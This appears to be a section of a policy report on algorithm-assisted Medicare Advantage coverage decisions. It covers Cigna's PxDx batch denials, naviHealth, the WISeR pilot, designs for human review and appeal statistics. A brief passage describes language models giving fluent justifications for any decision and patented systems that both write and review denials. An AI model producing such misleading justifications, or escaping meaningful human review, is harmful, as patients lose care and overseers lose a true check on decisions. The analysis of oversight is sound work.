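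A reviewer who agrees with a forecast can usually close the case. To disagree, she may have to read further, write a justification and defend it to a supervisor. If the plaintiffs are right about naviHealth's 1 percent target, a coordinator who disagreed too often also risked discipline.

Mistakes also have uneven consequences. If a reviewer wrongly approves a week of care, the extra days appear in the plan's figures, but if she wrongly denies it, the patient may pay for the care or go home too early, and the reviewer may never hear about it. Without that feedback, even a conscientious reviewer could go on trusting a tool that often errs.

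### Cigna's PxDx and 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known dispute over how long a medical reviewer should take concerns PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. It involved payment claims for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars each, not post-acute care. According to former employees cited in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), an algorithm flagged claims for procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches.

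ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the system in March 2023. According to a summary of the findings in Becker's Payer Issues, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna physician told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." By comparison, the caseworkers in Los Angeles typically spent 37 or 38 seconds on one multiple-choice question.

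Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approved claims with the correct diagnosis codes. In court, it argued that the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how the process worked and when Cigna used it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

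Cigna's defense has some merit if a denial depends only on whether a diagnosis code is on a list, because a doctor who spent ten minutes on such a claim might reach the same answer. The speed of the reviews therefore does little to show that the denials were wrong, though it is strong evidence that nobody considered the individual patients. By ProPublica's account, PxDx was not an example of automation bias, because doctors who never opened the file had no contrary evidence to disregard.

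Patients suing Cigna in federal court in California allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that the insurer denied its members the "thorough, individualized physician review" that their policies guaranteed. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they said the case suited a class action because Cigna had applied one policy and process to everyone. If doctors had considered each patient separately, the claims would be harder to try together.

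On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reported for Law360. The request does not prove that Cigna broke the law or wrongly denied payment to all 3 million members.

### From Green's critique to conditions for oversight

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly cannot do the checking that oversight policies require. He also argued that requiring human oversight can legitimize a flawed algorithm, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of justifying the tool. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it was appropriate and that their form of oversight worked.

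The newer experiments support Green's first point with measurements from clinicians and caseworkers. But the caseworkers did better with a chatbot than without one, even when it was only 53 to 73 percent accurate. People who are poor at checking software's output may still make better decisions with it than without it. For a plan, the relevant comparison is between its reviewers' decisions with the tool and their decisions without it.

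Researchers have also recently developed frameworks to try to specify when oversight can work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control," in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. Faas and colleagues summarize four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over her own conduct (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues add that the organization has to provide time and resources.

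The table applies these conditions to a physician deciding whether to end Joan's nursing facility coverage. It splits knowledge into access to the facts and competence, because a reviewer can have one without the other.

| Condition | The physician has it if | She lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | She can read this week's nursing and therapy notes and call the facility | She sees only a summary and a predicted date |
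| Competence | She understands recovery from hip fracture and Medicare's skilled-care tests | She ends coverage because Joan has stopped improving, without considering maintenance therapy |
| Time and attention | She can finish reading before she decides | Her queue allows a minute or two per case |
| Power to change the outcome | Her approval takes effect | A manager has to agree to any stay longer than predicted |
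| Motive to use that power | Her employer checks whether her decisions were right | Her employer checks how closely they match the forecast |

Sterz and colleagues treat each of their conditions as necessary, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. A geriatrician who has full authority to extend Joan's stay but only 90 seconds to decide is still a poor safeguard.

Federal rules on coverage decisions address the reviewing physician's competence and access to the facts, but they leave her time and motive to disagree with the algorithm largely to the plan. A plan can prove her competence with a copy of her license, but to show that she had the time and motive, it would have to disclose her caseload and how it evaluates her work.

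## Designs for human review that have been proposed or tried

To make clinicians more likely to notice the software's mistakes, a payer can limit what the software may decide, hide its forecast until the clinician has read the chart, or require a call to the nursing facility before anyone ends coverage. Each measure addresses one kind of failure but not others. A Medicare pilot called WISeR is now testing the first measure in six states, where software can approve requests automatically but a person must make any denial. The pilot covers procedures such as spinal injections, so its results apply only partly to post-acute care.

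### Automatic approval, human denial

In this design, software can approve clear cases, but only a clinician can refuse care. Patients with simple cases get faster answers, and a person considers each request before coverage is denied. Insurers defend the design, and some state laws push payers toward it by barring automated denials. Care coordinators at naviHealth work under a similar rule.

The payer has to decide how confident the software must be before it approves a request by itself. Let p be the probability that the request meets the criteria, L the loss from a wrong approval, and c the cost of a human review. An automatic approval loses (1 − p) × L on average, so the payer should approve automatically when

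(1 − p) × L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L

Suppose L is $3,000, about the cost of six days in an SNF at traditional Medicare's average rate, and c is $60. Then p must exceed 1 − 60/3,000, or 0.98. At exactly 0.98, the payer would expect one mistake in 50 approvals, which would cost $3,000, the same as reviewing all 50 requests.

The threshold rises with the amount at stake. It is about 0.97 for a 30-day home health period at Medicare's average payment of $1,937, and above 0.99 for a whole SNF stay at $16,000. A plan that approves a stay one week at a time can therefore automate more approvals, but Joan Pruitt then faces a new decision every week.

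The formula assumes that human review is accurate. Suppose instead that a reviewer catches only a share s of the requests that fail the criteria. She also wrongly refuses a share f of those that meet them, and each wrong refusal costs the patient H. Automatic approval is then better when

(1 − p) × s × L < c + p × f × H

The table keeps the same L and c and sets H at $3,000 as well.

| Reviewer | s | f | Approve automatically if p exceeds |
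|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 1 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Misses one in five requests that should fail | 0.8 | 0 | 0.975 |
| Also refuses 2% of requests that should pass | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.951 |
| Refuses 5% of requests that should pass | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.918 |

Less accurate reviewers make automatic approval more attractive, because sending them a good request puts the patient at risk. If each review also costs the hospital and the patient $240 in delay, the threshold for automatic approval with a perfect reviewer falls from 0.98 to 0.90. A payer that counts only its own spending leaves out both the delay and H, so it will send too many requests to review.

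The software's probabilities also have to be accurate. If only 94 percent of the requests it scores at 0.98 meet the criteria, the payer loses an average of $180 on each approval, three times the cost of a review. Someone has to keep checking a sample of the automatic approvals to detect such errors.

### The sorting objection

Stacie Sutter, a billing company executive, told TechTarget that payers' physicians no longer review a random sample of requests and instead examine the cases that software has set aside. She objects that software decides which requests risk denial, and that providers don't know what causes it to set a case aside, so they can't tell whether adding clinical detail will help.

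Sorting claims between software and human reviewers can treat people unfairly even if every reviewer is fair. Suppose Joan and Carl Benning have equally good claims, but Joan's hospital describes her therapy in a scanned letter that the software cannot read. Carl gets an answer at once. Joan has to wait for a reviewer, and only she risks being wrongly denied by one. If such letters are more common for patients with complicated histories, those patients will receive more of the wrongful denials.

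A payer can reduce the problem by mixing random cases into reviewers' queues. In an invented example, software handles 1,000 requests. It approves 900, 10 of which should have been denied, and sets aside 100, 40 of which should be denied.

1. If reviewers see only the 100 requests that the software set aside, 40 percent of their cases deserve refusal. They may come to treat arrival in the queue as evidence against the patient.
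2. The payer adds 100 requests chosen at random from the 900 and does not tell reviewers which ones they are. About one of these should fail, so only about 20 percent of the cases in the larger queue deserve refusal.
3. The payer compares the results. Refusals among the random cases may reveal errors in the software's approvals, or they may reveal reviewers who refuse good requests. A second reviewer can settle which.

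At $60 a review, the extra cases cost $6,000. They need not delay anyone's care if the payer issues those 100 approvals first and lets them stand whatever the reviewer concludes. However, only the patients whom the software set aside can lose coverage, so the random cases help a payer measure how unfair the sorting is but do not make it fair.

Sutter also wants payers to publish approval rates, denial rates, overturn rates and turnaround times separately for requests that went to a clinician and requests that did not. Those figures would be hard to interpret alone because the two groups of requests differ, but the random cases would allow a fairer comparison.

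### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot, CMS began requiring advance review of 13 services in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. Each state has one technology company that handles the review requests. A provider may skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The pilot is due to run through 2031.

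High spending gave CMS a reason to look closely at skin substitutes. They accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the WISeR services in 2024, according to KFF figures reported in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Average spending per skin substitute service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200.

#### Who decides and who earns

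A licensed clinician must review every request that a company intends to refuse and confirm that it does not meet Medicare's criteria, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The rule does not require a clinician to review approvals. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask each time to discuss the case with a clinician at the company.

The company earns money from refusals. CMS bases each payment on the region's average Medicare spending on the service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. CMS pays nothing if the provider wins on resubmission or appeal, and it pays only once per patient for a given service. CMS argues that this encourages accurate first decisions, since the company pays for reviewing every resubmission.

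These terms weaken the incentive to refuse but don't remove it. Suppose that a refusal earns a company $500 if it stands, that every refused provider resubmits once, and that each resubmission costs the company $60 to review. If 60 percent of resubmissions succeed, a refusal still earns $140 on average, while an approval earns nothing. To reverse the incentive, CMS would have to charge companies more than it now does when a resubmission succeeds.

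CMS also audits the companies' accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and has published them. It found that a low quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent. In serious cases, CMS can take stronger steps, such as withholding payments or removing a company. By contrast, Medicare reimburses its regular regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) findings reported in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. A nurse at one of those contractors can therefore approve a request without costing her employer money.

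#### Refusals and delays

The companies were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours. The records and press accounts describe a bad start in all six states:

- In Washington, Virtix Health approved 47 percent of the requests it decided through March 30, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. CMS later required it to submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines, as reported in Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).
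- In Texas, Cohere Health told the public that its technology automates approvals and never denies care. Officials estimated that 62 percent of requests there won approval on the first try (HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*).
- In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in early February, some of them 23 days old. It took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.
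- In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it in late February. Zyter answered that the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews.
- In Ohio, Innovaccer missed two dates for opening its online portal. Before the launch it had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.
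- In Oklahoma, where Humata Health handles requests, a 65-year-old cattle farmer spent ten hours on the road to get one spinal injection, after learning on his first trip that he now needed approval (CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*).

According to EFF, two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, and some first requests probably lacked a document, so the refusals and low approval rates do not show that reviewers were wrong. The home health demonstration's 97 percent approval rate is not comparable because it includes corrected requests.

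The evidence on delay is stronger. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* reports that the University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers. Senator Maria Cantwell, who issued the report, opposes the pilot, but the figures come from hospitals, which know when they sent requests and received answers. The report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request, and he could walk again afterward.

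Hanson points out that the letters do not show how individual patients fared. They also contain little information about how long each clinician spent on a refusal or what the software showed them. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, EFF doubts that the clinician rule is enough and says its value depends on whether the clinician has time to evaluate the request and authority to override the software. EFF also wants stronger legal limits on government use of automated decisions (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

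#### Fewer procedures, for uncertain reasons

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before the launch and in the six months after it. Relative to other states, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other WISeR services by 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services outside the program did not change significantly, which supports the view that WISeR caused the drop. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether patients had gone without wasteful care or necessary care.

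Some of those patients may still have been waiting for a procedure. Washington hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight. If every procedure in a 26-week period moved back by two to six weeks, between 8 and 23 percent would fall outside the period, even if every patient eventually had one. Later data can distinguish postponement from a lasting reduction, because it will include the postponed procedures.

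If Innovaccer did approve everything in Ohio in the early months, refusals could not have reduced care there then. A drop in Ohio during those months as large as elsewhere would suggest that paperwork and uncertainty discouraged providers from offering the procedures.

#### How far WISeR carries over to post-acute care

CMS's WISeR pilot excluded Medicare Advantage, emergency services, services that Medicare covers only for hospital inpatients, and any service whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. An SNF admission or continued stay would fit poorly within those limits. Reviewers decide only once whether a spinal injection meets published criteria, but those reviewing Joan's stay have to decide repeatedly, as her condition changes, whether she still needs daily skilled care. WISeR's approval rates therefore can't be used to predict what would happen in nursing facilities.

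The delays are more relevant, because a wait of 15 to 20 days is about as long as the entire stay a tool might predict for Joan. A man whose injection comes seven weeks late has suffered, but the injection can still help him, whereas Joan can't get back the weeks when she should have been relearning to climb stairs. The pilot also shows that a payer can require a clinician to sign every refusal while giving the clinician's employer a reason to want refusals.

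CMS may extend WISeR to more urgent care, including air ambulance transport, cancer treatment and MRI scans, according to a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained. Providers may qualify for a planned exemption if they win approval for at least 90 percent of their requests over a review period, according to Forvis Mazars' *CMS WISeR Model* (2025). GAO concluded in May 2026 that the pilot effectively transfers decision-making authority to the companies and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

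### Judging the chart before seeing the forecast

A clinician who must review every denial can still defer to a number on her screen. To prevent that, a plan could hide the forecast until she has recorded her own judgment. For Joan, the review would run like this:

1. The physician reads the week's nursing and therapy notes without seeing the predicted date.
2. She writes down whether Joan needs daily skilled care now, how much longer she is likely to need it, and why. The system locks her answer.
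3. The forecast of 17 days appears, along with the facts behind it.
4. She may change her answer, but only by citing something in the chart that she had missed or misread.

The design addresses anchoring while preserving the software's main benefit, since the forecast may alert the physician to a diagnosis she overlooked. It also gives the health plan a record that an auditor can use to see how often physicians moved toward the forecast, and that a second physician can use to judge whether they were right to.

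The support for this design comes from the experiments on anchoring. Making a first judgment does not make people immune to anchoring, as the tumor cell experiment showed, though the pathologists may have forgotten their first answers after two weeks. A coverage reviewer would have her first judgment in front of her and would have to explain any change.

A plan could easily undermine the arrangement. If it sends cases to the physician only when the predicted date is near, she can roughly infer the tool's prediction when she receives Joan's file on day 15. A coordinator's summary may also reveal the date. The plan would have to keep the forecast out of the summary and send some cases at other times. The physician also needs time to write an answer, which a payer may not want to give her.

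### Using the forecast only to schedule a reassessment

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict partly as a scheduling aid. In a strict version of that design, the forecast could affect only when a nurse visits Joan or talks to her therapist. Coverage would continue until somebody reassessed her and found that she no longer met the test. This would prevent coverage from ending automatically on the predicted date.

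A Danish project used software in this way for older people who receive care at home, although no insurance coverage was at stake. Fournaise, Lauridsen and colleagues (2021), in *Prevention of AcuTe admIssioN algorithm (PATINA)*, describe the weekly routine:

1. An algorithm compares the amount of home care that each person received over the past month with the amount over an earlier six months. A large enough relative increase triggers an alert, since people often need more help shortly before an emergency hospital admission.
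2. On Monday, the nurse receives a list of the people with alerts and a graph of each person's care.
3. By Wednesday, she assesses each of them with a questionnaire on matters such as daily functioning, frailty, medicines, falls, weight and dehydration. She also uses the care record and what she knows of the person from her daily work.
4. If the same person appears again the next week, she compares the person's condition with the last assessment and repeats the assessment if it has worsened.

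The algorithm does not identify why someone needs more help, so the nurse has to find the cause. It also doesn't recommend a treatment or an amount of care. The nurse gets two training sessions of about two hours each before her team starts.

The researchers planned a randomized trial with 20 home care teams in three municipalities, covering about 6,500 people aged 65 and over. Every team would start with usual care and switch to the alerts in random order between June 2020 and May 2021. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare teams that have switched with teams that have not. The main outcome was emergency hospital admission.

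The 2021 paper is a protocol, so it describes how to run and test such a system but contains no evidence that the alerts kept people out of the hospital. Each team received the algorithm and the questionnaire together, so a good result could come from the questionnaire alone. Another limit of the design is that the nurses knew when their team had switched.

A nurse spends time on an unnecessary assessment when the PATINA algorithm in Denmark flags someone who is well. But if an American health plan's software wrongly suggests that Joan is ready to leave, the extra review gives somebody a chance to end her coverage by mistake. A plan could avoid this by using forecasts to time discharge planning while keeping coverage reviews on a fixed schedule.

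People disagree about how often those coverage reviews should take place. The PAC MA Coalition's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization in Post-Acute Care* (2025) proposes a limit of one a week. The coalition represents nursing facilities, home health agencies and other providers, along with one patient advocacy group, so most of its members gain from fewer reviews. Milliman recommended reviewing patients more often. Both positions are reasonable. The facility's own therapists could reassess Joan several times a week to decide whether she is ready to go home, without asking the plan to decide her coverage each time.

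### Handing over uncertain and unusual cases

Software can also pass a case to a person when its estimate is unreliable. Gaube and colleagues call this handover and distinguish it from error detection, in which a person has to notice that an output is wrong. Handover is easier for the reviewer because the system flags the cases that need her attention.

A tool might refer Joan's case to a human reviewer for either of two reasons. Its estimate may be uncertain because similar patients had very different stays, or its data may include few patients like her, for example because she has a rare muscle disease. The second problem is easy to miss because a model can produce a precise figure from very little relevant data. A developer could guard against it by requiring a minimum number of close matches before the tool gives any figure.

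Uncertainty about length of stay may be too common for this rule to save much work. In the earlier example with an average of 16.6 days, the middle 80 percent of patients need about 6 to 31 days. If the plan referred every patient whose range was wider than ten days, it would refer the whole group. That would be the right result for a decision to end coverage, because the tool should not decide any of these cases.

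The design also fails when the tool's data omit something relevant about the patient. Joan and Carl looked alike in the hospital's data, and thousands of earlier patients may have looked like them too. A model with no information about stairs or an open wound would find plenty of close matches. Handover can therefore identify patients who are unusual in the data, but it misses those whose homes or recoveries are unusual in ways nobody recorded.

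The framework by Gaube and colleagues recommends checking decisions at more than one level. A clinician can correct a single decision as it happens, while developers look for patterns over weeks and compliance staff enforce the rules. In a health plan, a physician who extends Joan's stay because of her stairs corrects only her case. Someone at the next level could notice that physicians keep extending stays for this reason and add a question about stairs.

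### Reasons tied to the coverage test and the chart

Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can force them to connect each decision to the patient. The PAC MA Coalition complains that plans' denial notices often lack enough detail for providers to respond to them. Washington hospitals made the same complaint about WISeR refusals, and CMS told Virtix that some of the company's decision letters were blank or incomplete.

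The coalition would have CMS require one request form for all plans, including a field for why care in that setting is reasonable and necessary. A plan could hold its own reviewers to a matching standard by requiring three things before a denial takes effect:

- the part of Medicare's coverage test that the patient fails
- a dated entry in her chart that supports the finding
- what has changed since the plan last approved care

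"Patient has reached her expected length of stay" would fail all three. A reviewer could give a better reason by citing a therapist's note from the previous day that Joan climbed 12 steps safely without help, and explaining why her remaining exercises no longer need a therapist's skill. That reason might still be wrong, but her doctor could check it and respond to it.

For continued-stay reviews, the coalition wants facilities to submit mainly new information, such as recent progress and changes in medicines, so that staff would not have to send the same pages every week. The reviewer still needs the earlier notes, because "walked 50 feet" could mean rapid progress or a setback, depending on how far the patient walked before. The coalition's list includes clinical notes from admission onward.

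A reviewer could still follow the forecast and then look for a sentence in the chart to justify it. The requirement would make that harder when the chart clearly supports more care, but not in borderline cases, where she can usually find support for either decision.

### Language models that collect the evidence

Language models could help a reviewer with 40 pages of notes and little time by finding the relevant chart entries. According to TechTarget, payers and providers already use such models to draft submissions and handle appeals, and other tools extract data from records and match it to payers' rules.

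It could also mislead her by leaving something out. Suppose a decision depends on 12 facts and a model reports each one correctly 97 percent of the time, with independent errors. It would get all 12 right in about 69 percent of cases (0.97¹²), so nearly a third of its summaries would contain a mistake.

The kind of mistake a model makes matters as much as the number of mistakes. If it misses a wound that needs daily nursing, Joan could lose coverage, and if it records a wound she doesn't have, the plan pays for care she doesn't need. A single accuracy figure combines these errors, so a vendor should report them separately and count how many of each would have changed a decision.

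The results companies have made public fall well short of this. Sutter said that her company and a national insurer had automated radiology requests from end to end, with answers within an hour and a "92% success rate." She did not define success, and the figure may count requests that were processed without human involvement, which would not show whether the answers were correct. Radiology requests also use fairly standard fields, whereas a nursing facility chart changes every day. EFF asked CMS for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented output in the WISeR companies' technology, and after reading the first large release, it wrote that important questions about those systems remained.

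The risk of wrongly denying care is lower if the model may only support approval. The model would have to show a passage from the chart for each criterion, and any case with a missing passage would go to a clinician. Before denying care, the clinician would have to read the notes herself rather than rely on the model's summary, because the model may have missed evidence of a need.

Language models could also make written reasons less useful, because a model can produce a fluent justification for almost any decision, with chart entries to support it. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter, patent filings by UnitedHealth Group subsidiaries describe systems that would write authorization requests, decide them, appeal the denials and review the appeals. The filings do not show that the company uses these systems. But if the same software both drafts and checks the reasons,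 the three-part explanation no longer shows that a person considered Joan's case.

### Calling the treating clinician before a denial

Some facts don't reach the chart in time, so a physician who plans to end Joan's coverage could first call the facility. The physician could ask what has happened in the past two days, what would worry the staff if Joan left on Friday, and whether she can manage her stairs, which her therapist may know more about than her doctor does.

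WISeR offers such a conversation only after a refusal, and the provider has to request it. In Arizona, physicians reported spending more than an hour on the phone to arrange a discussion, then waiting weeks for it. By then the refusal has delayed the patient's care. A call before the decision makes the payer responsible for arranging the conversation and can prevent a mistaken refusal.

The PAC MA Coalition objects that plans often change or end care without consulting providers. It doesn't propose a mandatory call, but two of its proposals would work well with one. It wants plans to answer requests for post-acute care within 24 hours, instead of the 72 hours allowed for expedited requests, and it wants automatic approval if a plan misses the deadline during a stay. Plans would then have a strong reason to reach the facility promptly. Facilities would need a matching duty to answer, because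 they could otherwise gain extra days by ignoring calls.

Calls take time that reviewers may not have. If each of a naviHealth medical director's 16 or so coordinators referred one case a day and the director intended to deny half of them, eight calls of 15 minutes would take two hours a day. A company that regards the calls as part of the decision can spare that time, and the calls would make a careless denial take longer than an approval.

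The treating clinician has an incentive to support continued coverage because her facility has an interest in longer stays, and she may also find it hard to tell a frightened patient that coverage should end. The reviewer should therefore ask her for facts that can be checked against the notes, rather than a general feeling that the patient needs another week. A fall the night before, for example, will have left an incident report.

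### Designs and their evidence

The designs work best together. Reviewing randomly selected cases helps check automatic approvals, and calling the facility can uncover missing facts that handover cannot reveal.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval, human denial | Slow answers to easy requests; denials that no person considers | Mixed: WISeR uses the human-denial rule, but with long delays and no measure of whether refusals were correct |
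| Random cases in the queue | Suspicion of every case that software sets aside; undetected errors in approvals | Reasoning from sampling methods |
| Chart before forecast | Anchoring on the predicted date | Indirect: experiments on anchoring in other tasks |
| Forecast only schedules a reassessment | Automatic cutoff on the predicted date | Indirect: the PATINA protocol shows the method in Danish home care, without results or coverage decisions |
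| Handover of uncertain or unusual cases | Confident estimates for patients the tool cannot judge | Theoretical: a general framework for oversight |
| Reasons tied to the test and chart | Denials based on averages or on no stated ground | Indirect: complaints about notices that lacked reasons |
| Language model collects evidence | Facts buried in long records | Weak: one company's undefined success rate, in radiology |
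| Call before denial | Recent facts missing from the chart | Indirect: complaints about slow calls after WISeR refusals |

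## What appeals and audits reveal after a denial

Medicare Advantage plans can choose whether to adopt most of these review designs. If Joan Pruitt's plan ends her nursing facility coverage, the person who hears her appeal may be the first one outside the plan to examine the decision. Appeals correct many mistakes, and regulators and critics also use the results to judge how plans review care. But most patients never appeal, and an appeal decides only whether Joan still qualifies for coverage. Its result doesn't show whether her plan's reviewer read her chart, or how thoroughly.

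### Two days to contest the end of coverage

When a plan ends SNF or home health coverage, the patient can make a fast-track appeal to an outside reviewer. CMS created the procedure after settling a lawsuit, *Grijalva v. Shalala*, as it explained in the Federal Register (2003). The reviewer is a Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), a company under contract with Medicare. If Joan's plan wants to stop paying on day 17, the rules that FindLaw reproduces set this timetable:

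1. **Day 15.** The SNF gives Joan a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which lists the date coverage ends, the date she starts to owe money and how to appeal. She must sign it and be able to understand it. If the notice is invalid, the plan has to keep paying until two days after she receives a valid one.
2. **Day 16, noon.** Joan must phone or write to the QIO by this time.
3. **Day 16, close of business.** The plan sends her a detailed explanation containing facts specific to her case. It also sends the QIO the records needed to support its decision.
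4. **Day 17, close of business.** The QIO, having asked Joan for her views, announces its decision. The rule gives it until the end of the day after it receives the records.

Joan can ask for a copy of whatever the plan sent to the QIO. The copy helps her check the plan's facts, but it won't include a length-of-stay forecast unless the plan sent one.

If the QIO rules for Joan, her coverage continues. If it rules for the plan, she owes for any day she stayed after the date on the notice. The plan pays for extra days only if it delayed the decision by sending records late, or if the QIO postponed its decision for lack of information. Medicaid protects patients better during an appeal, because existing services continue until a hearing if the patient appeals on time.

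A patient who loses has 60 days to ask for a second review, which can take up to 14 days. In Medicare Advantage, the QIO that made the first decision also reconsiders it, while traditional Medicare sends the case to a different organization, according to Acentra Health, the QIO for 29 states. After that, the patient can appeal to an administrative law judge, then to Medicare's appeals council, and then to a federal court. A patient who wins at any of these levels gets back what she paid for covered days, but she has to pay first. At one Connecticut nursing home, a shared room cost an average of $415 a day, according to KFF Health News, so waiting 14 days for the second review would cost $5,810.

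The fast-track procedure covers only the end of a service. Medicare Interactive, a guide for beneficiaries, notes that the process is different when a plan reduces care. If Joan's plan authorizes six home visits instead of 15, she first has to appeal to the plan. Once the six visits run out and the plan refuses more, she should receive a termination notice, because the notice rule, as published by FindLaw, treats the end of a preauthorized block of care as a termination.

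### Why few patients appeal

Joan has less than a day to decide whether to appeal, and she may be in pain or confused. She has to decide before she sees the plan's detailed explanation.

Nicole Fallon, a vice president at LeadingAge, told McKnight's, a long-term care trade publication, that patients are also often reluctant to appeal because they must pay privately if they lose. Until 2025, patients who went home to avoid that bill lost their right to a fast-track appeal. LeadingAge's *New Year, New NOMNC and DENC Forms* explains that patients can now leave the facility and still appeal. The same change sent late appeals to the QIO instead of the plan.

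Other patients don't appeal because they agree they are ready to leave, or because they accept the care the plan offers instead. Nobody publishes figures on how many patients have each reason, which is partly why appeal results are hard to interpret.

Appealing can also take a lot of effort from someone who is meant to be recovering. Lipschutz's *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* describes Mrs. S, an 82-year-old Connecticut woman with multiple sclerosis who had broken her leg. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks in an SNF. Her first termination notice came after seven days, when staff still used a mechanical lift to move her. She appealed that notice and five more over the next six weeks, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on phone calls and medical records. She left after the last denial. Pressure wounds that had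 developed during her stay then worsened, and surgeons amputated her leg. This account comes from the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, and it can't establish that a longer stay would have saved the leg.

### Another notice after a successful appeal

Mrs. S received repeated notices because a QIO decision settles only whether coverage should end on one date. The plan can review the patient again and set another date. This rule is reasonable because a patient who needs daily therapy one week may not need it the next. But the rules set no minimum interval between a successful appeal and the next notice.

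Patricia Maynard, an 80-year-old recovering from a hip replacement, won her first appeal against UnitedHealthcare and received another notice a few days later. Her lawyer told KFF Health News that the cycle repeated ten more times.

The best figures on repeat notices come from Acentra's review of its own SNF appeals between May 2024 and April 2025, which Lipschutz summarizes. Medicare Advantage members made up 51.6 percent of Medicare beneficiaries in Acentra's states but brought 93 percent of the appeals, about 12 times as many per person as in traditional Medicare. Repeat appeals explain part of the gap, because 27 percent of the Medicare Advantage notices repeated an earlier one from the same stay. Some plans issued repeat notices weekly. Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the plan in 77 percent of the repeat appeals.

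Acentra also found that 92 percent of the patients still needed skilled care when they received their notices. The figure covers only people who appealed, so it can't be applied to everyone whose coverage ended. Still, a plan that loses an appeal and loses again a week later probably learned little from the first decision.

CMS has tried to make plans explain repeat terminations. Since early 2025, if a patient has already won an appeal during the same stay, the plan's detailed explanation must describe the specific change in her condition since that appeal. A statement such as "now climbs 12 steps without help" might meet this requirement, but "completed expected length of stay" would not. Plans had until April 1, 2025 to adopt the revised form, and Acentra's data end that same month. It is therefore premature for Lipschutz to conclude from Acentra's findings that plans are not taking the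 requirement seriously enough.

The Center for Medicare Advocacy would also bar a new termination notice for at least 14 days after a patient wins an appeal. That would give Joan two weeks without another appeal. But if she recovered on the third day, her plan might pay for 11 days she didn't need, about $5,700 at traditional Medicare's average rate. Requiring evidence of a change is better targeted, as long as CMS verifies the stated changes.

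### What 19 insurers denied in June 2024

The most detailed public figures on post-acute denials come from two reports that the HHS inspector general issued in June 2026. Both cover requests made in June 2024 to 19 companies with 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, and the other report covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. The table uses KFF's summary of the figures, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

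| Setting | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCH | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| IRF | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| SNF | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

These were requests for admission, and the appeals went first to the insurers. A 95 percent overturn rate therefore means that the insurers almost always reversed their own decisions on appeal. The QIOs that hear fast-track appeals were not involved.

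Patients seeking long-term care hospital (LTCH) stays won more reversals per request than those seeking skilled nursing facility (SNF) stays, although the SNF overturn rate attracted the most attention. For every 1,000 LTCH requests, the insurers denied 650 and later reversed about 84 of those denials. For every 1,000 SNF requests, they denied 120 and later reversed about 21.

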